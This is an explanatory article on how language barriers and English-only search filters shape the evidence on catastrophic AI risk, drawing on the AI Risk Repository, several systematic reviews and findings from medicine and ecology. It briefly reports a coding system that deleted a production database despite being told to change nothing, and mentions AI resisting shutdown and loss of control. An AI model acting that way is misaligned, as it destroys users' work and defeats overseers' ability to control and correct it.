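# Language barriers in research on catastrophic AI risk

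## What a language barrier is in research on AI risk

Researchers and governments disagree about whether AI could one day cause harm on a very large scale. To learn what experts believe and why, people collect published papers, survey AI researchers and compare official documents from different countries. Much of this work happens only in English. A language barrier is anything about language that keeps a relevant text, idea or person out of the evidence. For example, a Chinese article may not appear in any English search, or a researcher may receive a questionnaire in a language she reads with difficulty.

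*Catastrophic AI risk* is the possibility that AI causes mass death, the collapse of societies, or harm on a similar scale. *Existential risk* is a stricter category that covers only human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be catastrophic, but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, and the name puzzles English speakers too. A 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, calls it "a piece of jargon" and recommends using "extinction risk" on some occasions because everyone understands that term.

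*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is one of several possible causes of catastrophe. Another is someone using an obedient AI system to build a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for severe cases, in which getting control back would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, experts disagree widely about the risk. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

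### What "expert consensus" refers to

People who write that experts agree about AI risk may be thinking only of a list of signatures. In October 2023, scientists from the United States, China, Britain and other countries met at Ditchley Park in England and jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Such a statement shows what its signatories were willing to sign, but gives no information about the thousands of researchers nobody asked.

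Others mean a report that a large group has drafted and reviewed. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. But it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular person in the writing or advisory groups, and Bengio and colleagues report disagreement on the likelihood of loss of control. The consensus in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is about what to study. It lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, and a person can support that research while thinking loss of control very unlikely.

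Claims about how many experts hold a view, or what reasons they give for it, need other evidence. Some of that evidence comes from *systematic reviews*, literature reviews that find and select documents by rules set and published in advance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), for instance, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and frameworks. Such a review can show which dangers scholars write about, but not how many researchers believe in them, because a few prolific authors can account for many of the documents.

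O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses and found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as what worried them most. A percentage like this describes, at best, the people on the *sampling frame*, the list of people who could have been invited to take the survey.

An analyst who compares policy documents uses laws, strategies and officials' speeches from several countries to judge how seriously each government takes extreme risk. Much of the surrounding material is *grey literature*, meaning reports, theses and other documents outside journals and academic presses. Governments mostly write for their own officials and citizens in their own official languages, so an analyst who reads only English depends on what others have chosen to translate.

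### Texts, terms and people

The simplest barrier is a text that nobody finds or reads. Most searches begin in an *indexing database*, a searchable catalogue of publications such as Scopus, and each covers some journals and languages better than others. Our World in Data's chart *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) illustrates the effect. To decide which articles concern AI, the data's producers use machine-learning models that only handle articles with an English title or abstract, so the count omits articles with neither. Many Chinese journals are also missing from the underlying sources. Our World in Data described an earlier version of the series, last updated in October 2025, as covering "English- and Chinese-language" publications. Two people who cite the chart a few months apart may therefore be citing counts with different language coverage.

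The data come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University whose staff know the problem well. A separate CSET brief, *Counting AI Research*, explains that the group added a major Chinese-language database, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, to a collection of mostly English sources, and that counts with and without it may differ.

Reviewers can also deliberately exclude texts with a *language filter*, a search setting or selection rule that keeps only documents in a given language. They usually do this because they cannot assess texts in languages they don't read. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews research on making large language models, the systems behind chatbots, safe in African and other languages with little available data. Its screening instructions list "English" among the conditions for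 including a paper, but also exclude papers that are "English-only". Taken together, these rules admit studies of other languages only if they are written in English.

An English abstract will get a Chinese paper past some of these gates, but the full paper will still go unread. A reviewer who works from the abstract learns the topic and main finding but misses the argument, which is often the part that matters in writing about risk.

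Even a bilingual reader with the full text can have difficulty, because a term may have no exact counterpart in the other language. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), for example, covers both safety against accidents and security against attackers. Such mismatches affect searches as much as translations, because databases match words rather than the ideas a reviewer is looking for.

English has no fixed standard to translate into, either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no agreed one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a broad reading, that already covers a real incident in which a coding system deleted an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.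 The incident would not meet the definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues also searched 130 works on the implications of advanced AI for scenarios of loss of control, and found that most of the works never used the phrase. An English keyword search for it would therefore have missed most of this English-language reading list. Searching with a translated keyword has the same problem, and the translation adds further uncertainty.

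Finally, a language barrier can keep researchers from being invited to a survey or from answering it well. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, but they point out that the researchers they sampled had also published in English, so the language of the questionnaire probably turned few of them away. The sampling frame had already excluded anyone who publishes on AI only in another language, and translating the questionnaire would not have reached them.

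### Language, nationality and workplace

"Chinese research" can mean research by Chinese citizens, research at institutions in China, or research in the Chinese language, and writers on AI easily confuse these meanings. A computer scientist at a university in Beijing might publish machine-learning papers in English and write essays about the dangers of AI in Chinese for a magazine. A database that sorts papers by country will list her papers under China, and a review limited to English sources can include them, but both will miss her views on risk. If she takes a job in Toronto, her new papers will count under Canada, but her nationality will stay the same and people who read only English still won't be able to read her essays.

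The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three senior scientists, including Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms. Many are speeches to audiences in China that were not promoted in English or in foreign media.

National statistics can hide this gap. Our World in Data links authors to the country of the institution where they worked when the article came out, whatever their country of origin. China's share of AI publications in OpenAlex, an open international index, rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% by 2025 (Hung, 2025, *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*). This shows that people at institutions in China publish a great deal that an international index covers, but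 it does not prove that Chinese views on AI are well represented. Membership lists can mislead in the same way. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing are among the senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and they bring knowledge that others lack, but their presence does not mean that anyone searched the Chinese-language literature.

"Western" is no more exact. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses it as shorthand for a community whose members move between San Francisco, Toronto and London, often without citizenship in any of those places. The paper acknowledges that it hardly makes sense to ask whether a San Francisco researcher of Chinese, Turkish or Nigerian origin is Western.

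### When a gap matters

Showing that a language barrier has distorted what people believe about AI risk requires separate answers to three questions, not just evidence of a language filter.

The effect of a language barrier depends on whether a search misses relevant work, whether the findings, arguments or degree of concern in that work differ from those in the work already included, and whether the difference changes a conclusion. A reader loses nothing by missing a Chinese article if its authors published the same findings in English. Similarly, a hundred unread articles that repeat familiar arguments would add little.

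The answer to the last question depends heavily on the conclusion. Suppose 3% of respondents to a survey put existential risk first, but the survey missed a fifth of the field, where the true figure is 10%. The corrected result is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%, which is higher but still a small minority. To bring the total up to 10%, about 38% of the missing researchers would have to put existential risk first. Claims that something does not exist are much easier to refute. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that at a US congressional hearing in June 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI, a claim that a handful of Chinese speeches is enough to refute.

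There is a good initial case that English-only research loses little. English is the working language of AI research, in China as elsewhere. *The anglicization of science in China* (Li, Zheng and Ni, 2024) examined 2.2 million publications from 183,457 projects that China's main public funder of natural science and engineering approved between 2010 and 2015. It found that 66.2% of the publications were in English and that the share rose over the years in every field. Rules for hiring, promotion and cash bonuses pushed researchers to publish in English, so the work they most wanted credit for was likely to appear where foreign readers could see it. Some of the scientists who discuss risk in Chinese have also taken a public position in English. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both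 of Tsinghua, were among the conveners of the Ditchley Park meeting. Technical arguments are also valid in any language, so an English reader will probably meet any sound reason to expect that an advanced AI system would resist shutdown, in some form.

On the other side, how much risk a society should accept and what its government should do are questions of policy, philosophy and public argument, which people often write about in national languages. Li and colleagues found that social-science projects used Chinese more than others did, but their data barely cover philosophy and law because they come from a science and engineering funder. European research that they cite found that English's share of publications ranged from 68% in Finland to 17% in Poland, and that local languages were widely used in the social sciences and humanities. The Chinese papers that Li and colleagues studied overlapped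 little with the English ones, and where a Chinese and an English paper matched closely, the Chinese one tended to appear first. Public discussion can also change quickly, and people who read only English depend on others to report the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank whose China programme works from Chinese-language sources and fieldwork, described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community views and discusses safety.

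Both cases could be true at once, since the first rests largely on technical papers and the second on essays, policy writing and speeches. The best figures, from Li and colleagues, also cover publications only up to 2020. That year, the Chinese government began to discourage universities from judging researchers by a mostly English-language index. It has since encouraged researchers, especially those with state funding, to publish in Chinese journals, so the two-thirds share may have changed.

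## How literature reviews exclude work by language

A systematic review reduces thousands of records to a short list of documents, and work in languages other than English can drop out at any stage. The AI Risk Repository is a good review to follow from start to finish because Slattery and colleagues published their query, their counts and a table of every document they kept. The Repository collects documents that classify AI risks, so readers can easily mistake its percentages for a measure of what experts worry about.

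### The query and its language filter

The search of Scopus took place on 4 April 2024. The query asked for records with at least one term from each of three groups in the title, abstract or keywords, and then applied a language filter:

| Part of the query | What it does |
|---|---|
| `"artificial intelligence" OR ai OR "artificial general intelligence" OR agi` | Picks out the technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. |
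| `framework OR taxonom* OR review` | Finds documents that classify or survey a subject. The asterisk matches both "taxonomy" and "taxonomies". |
| `risk OR harm OR hazard` | Narrows the results to possible damage. |
| `LIMIT-TO (LANGUAGE, "English")` | Keeps only records that Scopus lists as English. |

An article with no English in its record cannot match the first three parts of the query. But many journals that publish in Chinese, Spanish or Portuguese print an English title, abstract and keywords with each article, so those articles can match. The last part, the language filter, then removes them. The filter therefore mostly affects articles that an English-speaking reviewer could at least have judged by the abstract.

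Readers cannot tell from the published counts how many articles the filter removed. Scopus applies the filter before returning results, so the review's total of 17,288 records excludes those articles. Someone with access to Scopus could find the number by running the query with and without the filter and comparing the totals. Slattery and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The reviewers cite a practical reason for excluding non-English documents, "resource constraints related to their retrieval and translation". They tried to copy each risk into their database in the original authors' words, so a rough machine summary of a Chinese report would not have been enough. But this reason doesn't address whether the excluded documents differ from the included ones, and neither does the limitations section. That section covers the lack of double-checking when the team extracted risks, the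 exclusion of specialised classifications, and the untested reliability of the categories, but not language. Someone who reads the results and limitations but skips the methods will not learn that the review accepted only English documents.

### Screening

The team ran the same search on seven preprint servers, including arXiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. These servers hold mostly English papers, so this step added newer work but probably few papers in other languages.

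Two members of the team then screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. Stopping rules of this kind are meant to catch 95% of the relevant records. That target covers only records the query returned, so a review can meet it and still miss every relevant text in another language.

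The program can also misrank records that are in the set to be screened. The team knew of four key papers in advance, and the program ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. They attributed this to a bug and switched to a second model, which put the paper among its first two suggestions. The first model compared records by the words they contain. A record with a Spanish abstract shares few words with the English papers that reviewers have accepted, so a model like that would probably rank it low however relevant it was.

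After this stage the team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, some of which had come from outside the databases.

### Citation chasing and expert suggestions

Because databases miss some documents, reviewers also search in other ways. In *citation chasing*, they check the reference lists of the documents they have accepted and later works that cite those documents. They also ask experts what is missing. Slattery and colleagues did both, and have continued to take suggestions from experts and through a public form. Between May 2024 and December 2025, they received 122 suggestions and accepted 31, which brought the total to 74 documents and 1,725 risks. The risks overlap because two documents that both list privacy violations, for example, each contribute an entry.

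Their table of included documents records how each one entered and where its corresponding author worked. Sorted by route, it looks like this (the column for China includes Hong Kong):

| Route | Documents kept | From institutions in China |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 21 | 3 |
| Citation chasing | 13 | 3 |
| First round of expert suggestions | 9 | 2 |
| Later expert suggestions | 31 | 3 |
| Total | 74 | 11 |

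Only 21 of the 74 documents came from the database search, so the Scopus filter applied directly to little more than a quarter of the final list. The other search methods filled several gaps in Scopus's coverage. The experts supplied many government reports and recent preprints, which Scopus covers poorly. Citation chasing added work by authors from Iran, Portugal and India, as well as Peking University's *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*.

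None of this closed the language gap, because the review excluded non-English documents however they were found. Google Scholar, which the team used for citation chasing, lists works in many languages, but a reviewer who followed a citation there to a Chinese article would still have had to reject it. Citation chasing also starts from English documents, whose authors mostly cite work they can read.

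Expert suggestions have the most potential to help. About one in four later suggestions met the criteria, compared with roughly one in 630 database records (21 of 13,171), so a few well-chosen experts can change a review more than thousands of search results. But the team found many of its experts among people who had written frameworks it had already accepted, so it was asking people who publish in English. Some of them also read Chinese, and a bilingual expert can point to a Chinese document that has an English version.

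### Chinese documents that got in

Nine of the 11 documents from China in the Repository are papers by researchers at universities, laboratories and companies, on subjects such as the safety of language models. Like most technical work from China, these papers are in English, which supports the view that an English-only review misses little of that work. One of the nine, from Tsinghua University, assesses the safety of Chinese language models.

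The other two are policy documents that experts suggested. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025. Slattery and colleagues list both under English titles and do not record which language version they read, but the review's rule implies that an English text existed. No other entry in the table has a non-English title or a note about translation.

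Only these two documents on the list could plausibly have been written first in Chinese for Chinese readers, and foreigners could read them because someone chose to make them available. Organizations are more likely to translate a national framework than an internal debate or a critical essay, so the review can include China's official position but omit the arguments around it.

The contents of the two documents give some support to the opposite view. The coders matched the TC260 framework to 15 of the Repository's 24 narrower categories of risk, well above the median of eight. The 15 included the use of AI for weapons or mass harm, and AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. A Chinese government body had listed many of the same dangers as researchers at Google DeepMind. If Chinese lists of AI risks were wholly different from English ones, the framework should have been hard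 to match to the Repository's categories.

Two things weaken the inference. Experts who know the English literature picked the document, perhaps because it resembled that literature, and the coding method also favours a match. The team started from two English classifications, by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and revised them when risks did not fit. Coders put each risk into the single most suitable category. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework acts as a "lens" and may separate their results from the perspectives of the original papers. Coders would put a Chinese term with a somewhat different meaning into the nearest English category, and the counts would not show the difference.

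### A Spanish review of English papers

Literature reviews written in other languages can also exclude work that is not in English. Bas Graells, Tinoco Devia and colleagues (2024) wrote *Revisión sistemática de taxonomías de riesgos asociados a la Inteligencia Artificial* in Spanish for the Colombian journal *Analecta Política*, but their review of AI risk classifications accepted only articles in English.

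In July 2023, the team searched for English words in the titles of papers in six collections, including arXiv, PhilPapers and ScienceDirect. Three collections returned too many results, so the team took only the first 200 from each, sorted by relevance. With seven articles from elsewhere, they had 950 records. They examined 68 more closely and kept 36.

In a footnote they explain that English articles were more accessible to them and make up most of the academic literature on the subject. Unlike most reviewers, they also concede that this choice may create bias and miss risks discussed outside the English-speaking world. Since they write in Spanish, "accessible" presumably means that English papers are easier to find and obtain. Slattery and colleagues mention a different obstacle, the cost of translation. Even a reviewer who reads Spanish well may have no convenient place to search for Spanish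 papers on AI risk.

The claim that most of the literature is in English is plausible, but the review's search could not have tested it. Searching mostly English collections with English terms will return English papers however much work exists in other languages.

Bas Graells and colleagues divided the articles into those that classify risks by the resulting harm and those that classify them by its cause. Of the 27 articles on harms, 20 mention disinformation, 20 mention privacy, nine mention cyberattacks, and eight mention what they call strategic technologies, mainly the design of biological and chemical weapons. The most common entry among the articles on causes is *misalignment*, in which an AI system competently does something other than what its developers intended. Ten articles include it, and nine include malicious use. Of the articles on causes, 73% refer to catastrophic or existential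 risks in the title or abstract, compared with 15% of those on harms. Bas Graells and colleagues suggest that scholars have identified what might cause a catastrophe but not the concrete forms it could take.

The team's low count for cyberattacks is a warning that search filters can distort a review's findings. To avoid papers about a single discipline, the team excluded titles with a word beginning in "cyber" or "bio" from most of its database searches. It then found that articles mentioned cyberattacks and the design of weapons, including biological weapons, less than any other threats, and called for more attention to both. The query may have caused part of that shortage. The team acknowledges the problem in another footnote and reports that the "cyber" exclusion removed 12 results on arXiv. It could count those papers because it was already searching arXiv, but it had no comparable way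 to count excluded Spanish papers because it never searched for any.

Another of the review's exclusion rules matters more for anyone studying expert opinion. The review left out articles that list the risks of AI in order to argue that people generally overestimate them. It explains that these articles take the opposite position from the rest, and adds that excluding them does not deny the validity of scepticism. The rule does little harm to a catalogue of risks, since sceptics usually discuss risks that others have already named. But it makes the review useless for estimating how many scholars are worried, and searching in more languages would not fix this, because the same rule would still exclude nearly all the sceptics.

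The review's conclusion proposes a study comparing the risks and causes in Spanish-language articles and collections with those in English-language ones. Such a study could show whether the missing work differs, which the review itself cannot show.

Their article also shows that a review can lose little by missing a text. Its English title and abstract contain terms from all three groups in the Repository's query, so any database that held it would have returned it, and the language filter would then have removed it. It is not among the Repository's 74 documents. But all 36 classifications it covers are in English, so an English-speaking reviewer could find them without it. The reviewer would miss the article's analysis, including the contrast between 73% and 15%.

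### The same rule in other reviews

Systematic reviews of this subject are fairly recent. An early one, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021), covered only peer-reviewed work, and just 16 articles qualified. With so few, one or two articles in another language could have changed its results noticeably. But excluding preprints and think-tank reports also leaves out a great deal of English writing on AGI. Bas Graells and colleagues later included the review among the documents they analysed, describing it as one of only two earlier reviews of AI risk classifications they could find.

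In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed work on risks large enough to affect whole societies or economies, so their review is the closest of these to catastrophic risk. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and a legal database for exact English phrases such as "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm", and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract. The team then checked 112 documents thoroughly, kept 86, and identified 13 categories of risk in them, including loss of control, and 50 possible sources.

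Their criteria require work to be in English and list "non-English" as a ground for exclusion, but they give no reason for this. They do explain that they left out blogs, newspapers and other non-academic sources because they had not found them useful. They discuss five limitations, including the small number of databases and the chance that they missed important keywords. Language is not one of the five, although both of those problems are worse for work in other languages.

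The reviewers also publish a table of the 26 documents they rejected at the last stage, with a reason for each. Most did not discuss risks, a few did not concern AI or large-scale harm, and for two the team could not find the full text. None was rejected for its language. However, the table doesn't show whether the English-only rule excluded no documents or several hundred. Reviewers normally give individual reasons only for documents that reach the last stage, and a non-English document would have been removed earlier, by the database settings or during title and abstract screening.

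*AI Risk* (2026), a review of what authors mean when they call AI a risk, still required the full text to be in English and excluded "all other languages". Language could matter a good deal here, since the review is about the meaning of a word.

Still, language is only one of many filters, and the others can also exclude a lot of work. Only ten of the 36 classifications that Bas Graells and colleagues selected appear among the Repository's 74 documents. All 36 were available before the Repository's search, both teams were looking for broad classifications of AI risk, and both read only English. They differed in where they searched, whether they looked at abstracts or only titles, and what they counted as a classification. Because two English-only reviews can overlap so little, someone who wants a fuller picture of the field might gain as much from a second English search as from a first Chinese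 one. However, a Chinese search would test whether the English literature, which reviewers have already sampled several times, is representative of the field.

### What "3% of frameworks" can mean

Only 3% of the frameworks in the Repository mention *AI welfare*, the possibility that AI systems could have experiences and that people could mistreat them. That is two of the 72 documents that contained risks the coders could classify. One is a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues at Portland State University. The other is a later version of the review by Uuk and colleagues, which includes a category for harm to animals and to AI systems capable of suffering. Uuk and colleagues had read the 2016 paper, which is on their list of 86, so the two documents are not fully independent.

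The two documents are themselves reviews, like many others in the Repository. Slattery and colleagues count 20 narrative surveys of existing literature and seven systematic reviews among the included documents. A language filter in one of these carries over into the Repository. Even if Slattery and colleagues had accepted documents in every language, they would still have included the results of a review that accepted only English.

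The Repository excludes documents about a single category of risk, so papers entirely about AI welfare do not affect the 3% figure, however many are published. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, is in the bibliography of the Repository's own article but not among the 74 documents. The figure therefore does not measure the share of the literature on AI risk that concerns AI welfare.

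The figure also doesn't measure how many experts take the idea seriously, because the coders recorded whether a document presents a risk, not whether its authors consider it likely. This limit also applies to the categories closest to catastrophe. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appears in 49% of the documents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appear in 60%. The Repository also counts some teams more than once. It includes three documents by Weidinger and colleagues, and both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bas Graells and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the fullest version of each classification.

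The figure shows only that broad classifications of AI risk that are available in English, and that this team found, rarely include AI welfare. Extending this claim to frameworks in all languages would require evidence that those unavailable in English are similar.

Missing frameworks are much more likely to make an exact percentage wrong than a word like "rarely". Suppose the team added ten frameworks in other languages and two of them discussed AI welfare. The number of documents that mention it would double, but the share would rise only to about 5%, and "rarely" would still be accurate. A single document can change an exact percentage. Multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, appear in five documents, or 7%. One of the five is the framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which was included only because an expert suggested it and it was available in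 English. Without it, the figure would have been just under 6%.

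## When leaving out a language changes the result

The error in an English-only review depends on how much work it misses and how different that work is from the work it includes. A short formula combines the two.

### The size of the error

Suppose a reviewer wants to know what fraction of papers on AI risk take a certain position, for example that loss of control is likely. Let u be the share of relevant papers that exist only in other languages. Let pE be the fraction of English papers that take the position, and pO the fraction of the other papers that do. The true share is an average of the two fractions, weighted by the number of papers behind each:

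true share = (1 − u) × pE + u × pO

An English-only review reports pE, so it is off by:

error = pE − true share = u × (pE − pO)

In an invented example, a field has 1,000 papers, of which 200 are in languages other than English (u = 0.2). The position appears in 480 of the 800 English papers (pE = 0.6) and in 60 of the other 200 (pO = 0.3). The reviewer reports 60%, but the true figure is 540 of 1,000, or 54%. The error is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06, or six percentage points.

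The error is zero if either factor is zero, so a reviewer can miss any number of Chinese papers and still get the right percentage if they contain the same mix of views as the English ones. The editorial *Bias in Reporting of Genetic Association Studies* (2005) warns that researchers "have no way of knowing what they have missed". That is true of trials that nobody published, but a reviewer who suspects she has missed Chinese papers can look for them.

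A reader can set limits on the error without knowing pO. In the invented example, the true figure would be 48% if none of the other papers took the position and 68% if all of them did. In the AI Risk Repository, 49% of documents mention AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones. If a fifth of all relevant documents were in other languages, the true figure would be between 39% and 59% by the same calculation.

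### Three kinds of claim

Loosely worded claims about how common a view is, such as "frameworks rarely include AI welfare", usually remain true even if the estimate is off by a few percentage points. In the invented example, "most papers take this position" is true unless 10% or fewer of the non-English papers take it.

Claims about which concern ranks first are easier to overturn, because the top two may be close. Suppose 40% of English papers discuss privacy and 35% discuss loss of control, while in other languages the figures are 20% and 50%. If a fifth of all papers are in other languages (u = 0.2), the combined figures are 36% for privacy and 38% for loss of control. The order reverses even though neither combined figure differs from the English one by more than four points.

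Real rankings can be close. Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022) reviewed 262 Chinese-language articles and found that 99 discussed privacy, 95 equality and 88 threats to human agency, a category that includes what happens if AI surpasses people. Only 11 articles separate first place from third. Zhu searched only for "AI ethics" and warns that this may have missed articles by scholars who prefer "governance".

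The most fragile claims are those that nobody has proposed an idea or reported a finding, such as Thomas Mahnken's suspicion that China had no debate about the risks of AI. A single document can refute such a claim, however small u is. In January 2004, Chinese scientists reported that the H5N1 strain of bird flu had infected pigs, which can also catch human flu viruses and so might help the strain spread to people. They published only in Chinese, in a small veterinary journal, and the World Health Organization did not learn of the result until August, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *English Is the Language of Science. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. One paper would not have visibly changed any percentage about the flu literature, but until August an official who relied on English sources could have wrongly believed that nobody had found the virus in pigs.

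### Evidence from medicine

Most measurements of the effect come from medicine, where reviewers often combine trials in a *meta-analysis*, which averages the trials' results and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones.

Egger, Zellweger-Zähner and colleagues (1997), in *Language bias in randomised controlled trials published in English and German*, tested whether researchers in German-speaking Europe were more likely to publish in English when a treatment appeared to make a difference. They searched five leading German-language journals by hand, then looked for English trial reports by the same first authors from about the same time. Of the 62 pairs, they excluded 19 that were duplicate publications and three that lacked the necessary statistics. In the remaining 40 pairs, 62% of the English reports had a statistically significant main result, compared with 35% of the German ones.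 The English and German reports were similar in quality, and a significant result was the only characteristic that predicted publication in English. It multiplied the odds by 3.75, although with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be between 1.25 and 11.3.

Despite the large gap of 27 points, Morrison, Polisena and colleagues (2012) found that leaving out non-English trials had little effect on the results of whole meta-analyses. *The Effect of English-Language Restriction on Systematic Review-Based Meta-Analyses* covers studies that compared meta-analyses with and without these trials. None found a major difference in the estimated effect of treatment, though including the extra trials made the estimates more precise. Morrison and colleagues limited their conclusion to conventional medicine.

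In *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues re-analysed 59 randomly chosen reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical treatments. None of the reviews had restricted studies by language. The team removed every study whose only or main publication was not in English, recalculated the main results, and planned to consult the original reviewers wherever a result changed direction or statistical significance. No conclusion changed. The team's poster gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of changed conclusions as 0.6% in the text but 6% in the chart. The chart must be right, because finding no changes in 59 reviews cannot rule out a true rate of a few percent.

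These findings are compatible with Egger's because u was very small, with the team removing only 31 of 1,281 studies, about 2%. Even with a gap as large as the one between the German and English reports, leaving out 2% of trials would change the share with significant results by only about half a percentage point. *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, which examined 129 meta-analyses relevant to child health, also found few non-English studies. The reviewers had looked for them in 128 of the meta-analyses, but only 34 of the 780 included studies were non-English.

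However, a low u may partly reflect where reviewers looked. In the Cochrane review *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke*, 133 of the 267 studies were in Chinese. An earlier version had found many studies from China, so the reviewers also searched a Chinese medical database for the update. They searched no other non-English database and say they may have missed studies in other languages. The effect of searching only in English also depends on the topic. The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, summarised a later review of this research. English-only searches again seemed acceptable for most topics, but they affected results more in alternative medicine, perhaps because more of that research is in other languages.

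The German studies reported weaker results, but a reviewer can't assume that all non-English studies do. *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews* found somewhat larger effects in non-English studies across 14 meta-analyses, though the difference could have been due to chance. In *Local Literature Bias in Genetic Epidemiology*, Pan, Trikalinos and colleagues (2005) searched a Chinese database for studies of links between particular genes and diseases, and found 161. According to the commentary *Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses of Gene-Disease Associations*, these studies tended to be smaller than 309 studies from elsewhere but to report stronger links. The tendency was more pronounced among the Chinese studies in PubMed, an international index, than among those available only locally. Foreign readers who relied on PubMed would therefore have got an exaggerated picture of the Chinese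 findings.

### Evidence from ecology and conservation

Ecologists have found larger effects. In *Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses*, Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020) identified 40 articles that contained ecological meta-analyses and had at least one author at a Japanese institution. Although these teams presumably had someone who could read Japanese, 36 of the articles included only studies in English. Three included studies in both languages, and they supplied four meta-analyses with enough data to compare.

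In one of the four, on what happens to wildlife when farmers abandon rice fields, leaving out the Japanese studies reversed the answer. The English studies showed an average gain in biodiversity, while the Japanese studies, and all studies together, showed a loss. Japanese studies supplied 81% of the measurements, including nearly all of those on plants, amphibians and fish. The averages apparently differed because the English and Japanese studies covered different kinds of organisms and landscapes. Once Konno and colleagues accounted for this, the difference between languages was no longer significant.

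In a second meta-analysis, on how light affects the lifespan of leaves, the average effect was 23% stronger in English-language studies than in Japanese-language ones. Only a quarter of the measurements came from Japanese-language studies, so an English-only average would have overstated the combined effect by 7%. The other two meta-analyses, on forest thinning, showed no significant difference between languages in the main analysis. When the team used only measurements that came with a standard deviation, one of the two did show a significant difference, with larger effects in the Japanese-language studies.

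Konno and colleagues studied only four meta-analyses. They could only use ones with at least ten measurements in each language, which rules out cases where u is close to zero. They also treated several measurements from the same study as independent, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Their study shows that leaving out a language can reverse a result, but not how often this happens.

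*Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how much a whole field can miss. Working with 38 native speakers of 16 languages, the team screened 419,679 papers for tests of conservation measures, such as using guard dogs to protect livestock from wild cats. They found 1,234 relevant non-English studies, compared with 4,412 English ones, so u was about 22%, close to the invented example. An earlier survey, *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016), put the non-English share of conservation documents at 35.6%. The geologist Scott Montgomery told Smithsonian Magazine that the survey had made little effort to separate peer-reviewed research from other documents. The 2021 search covered only peer-reviewed journals, which answers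 his objection and may partly explain its lower figure.

The additional studies covered 217 bird species with no English evidence, an increase of 32%, along with 64 mammals and nine amphibians. They also increased the area of the world with any evidence by 25%. But studies in ten of the 16 languages tended to have weaker designs than English ones. The team did not test whether the extra studies would change any advice to conservationists.

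The two fields seem to disagree partly because they asked different questions. The medical researchers asked whether an average changed, and a few extra trials rarely change an average. Amano's team asked whether any evidence existed for a given species or place, which a single study can settle. But the rice-field result was also an average, so the subject matter must play a part. Konno and colleagues point out that medical reviewers usually study one species under controlled conditions, whereas ecologists combine work on many organisms and habitats. If people writing in different languages study different habitats, an English-only sample is skewed even if every study in it is sound.

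### Why authors choose one language over another

Authors often choose a language for reasons connected to what they have to say, so a language filter can change the result. If they chose at random, pE and pO would differ only by chance and the filter would do little harm.

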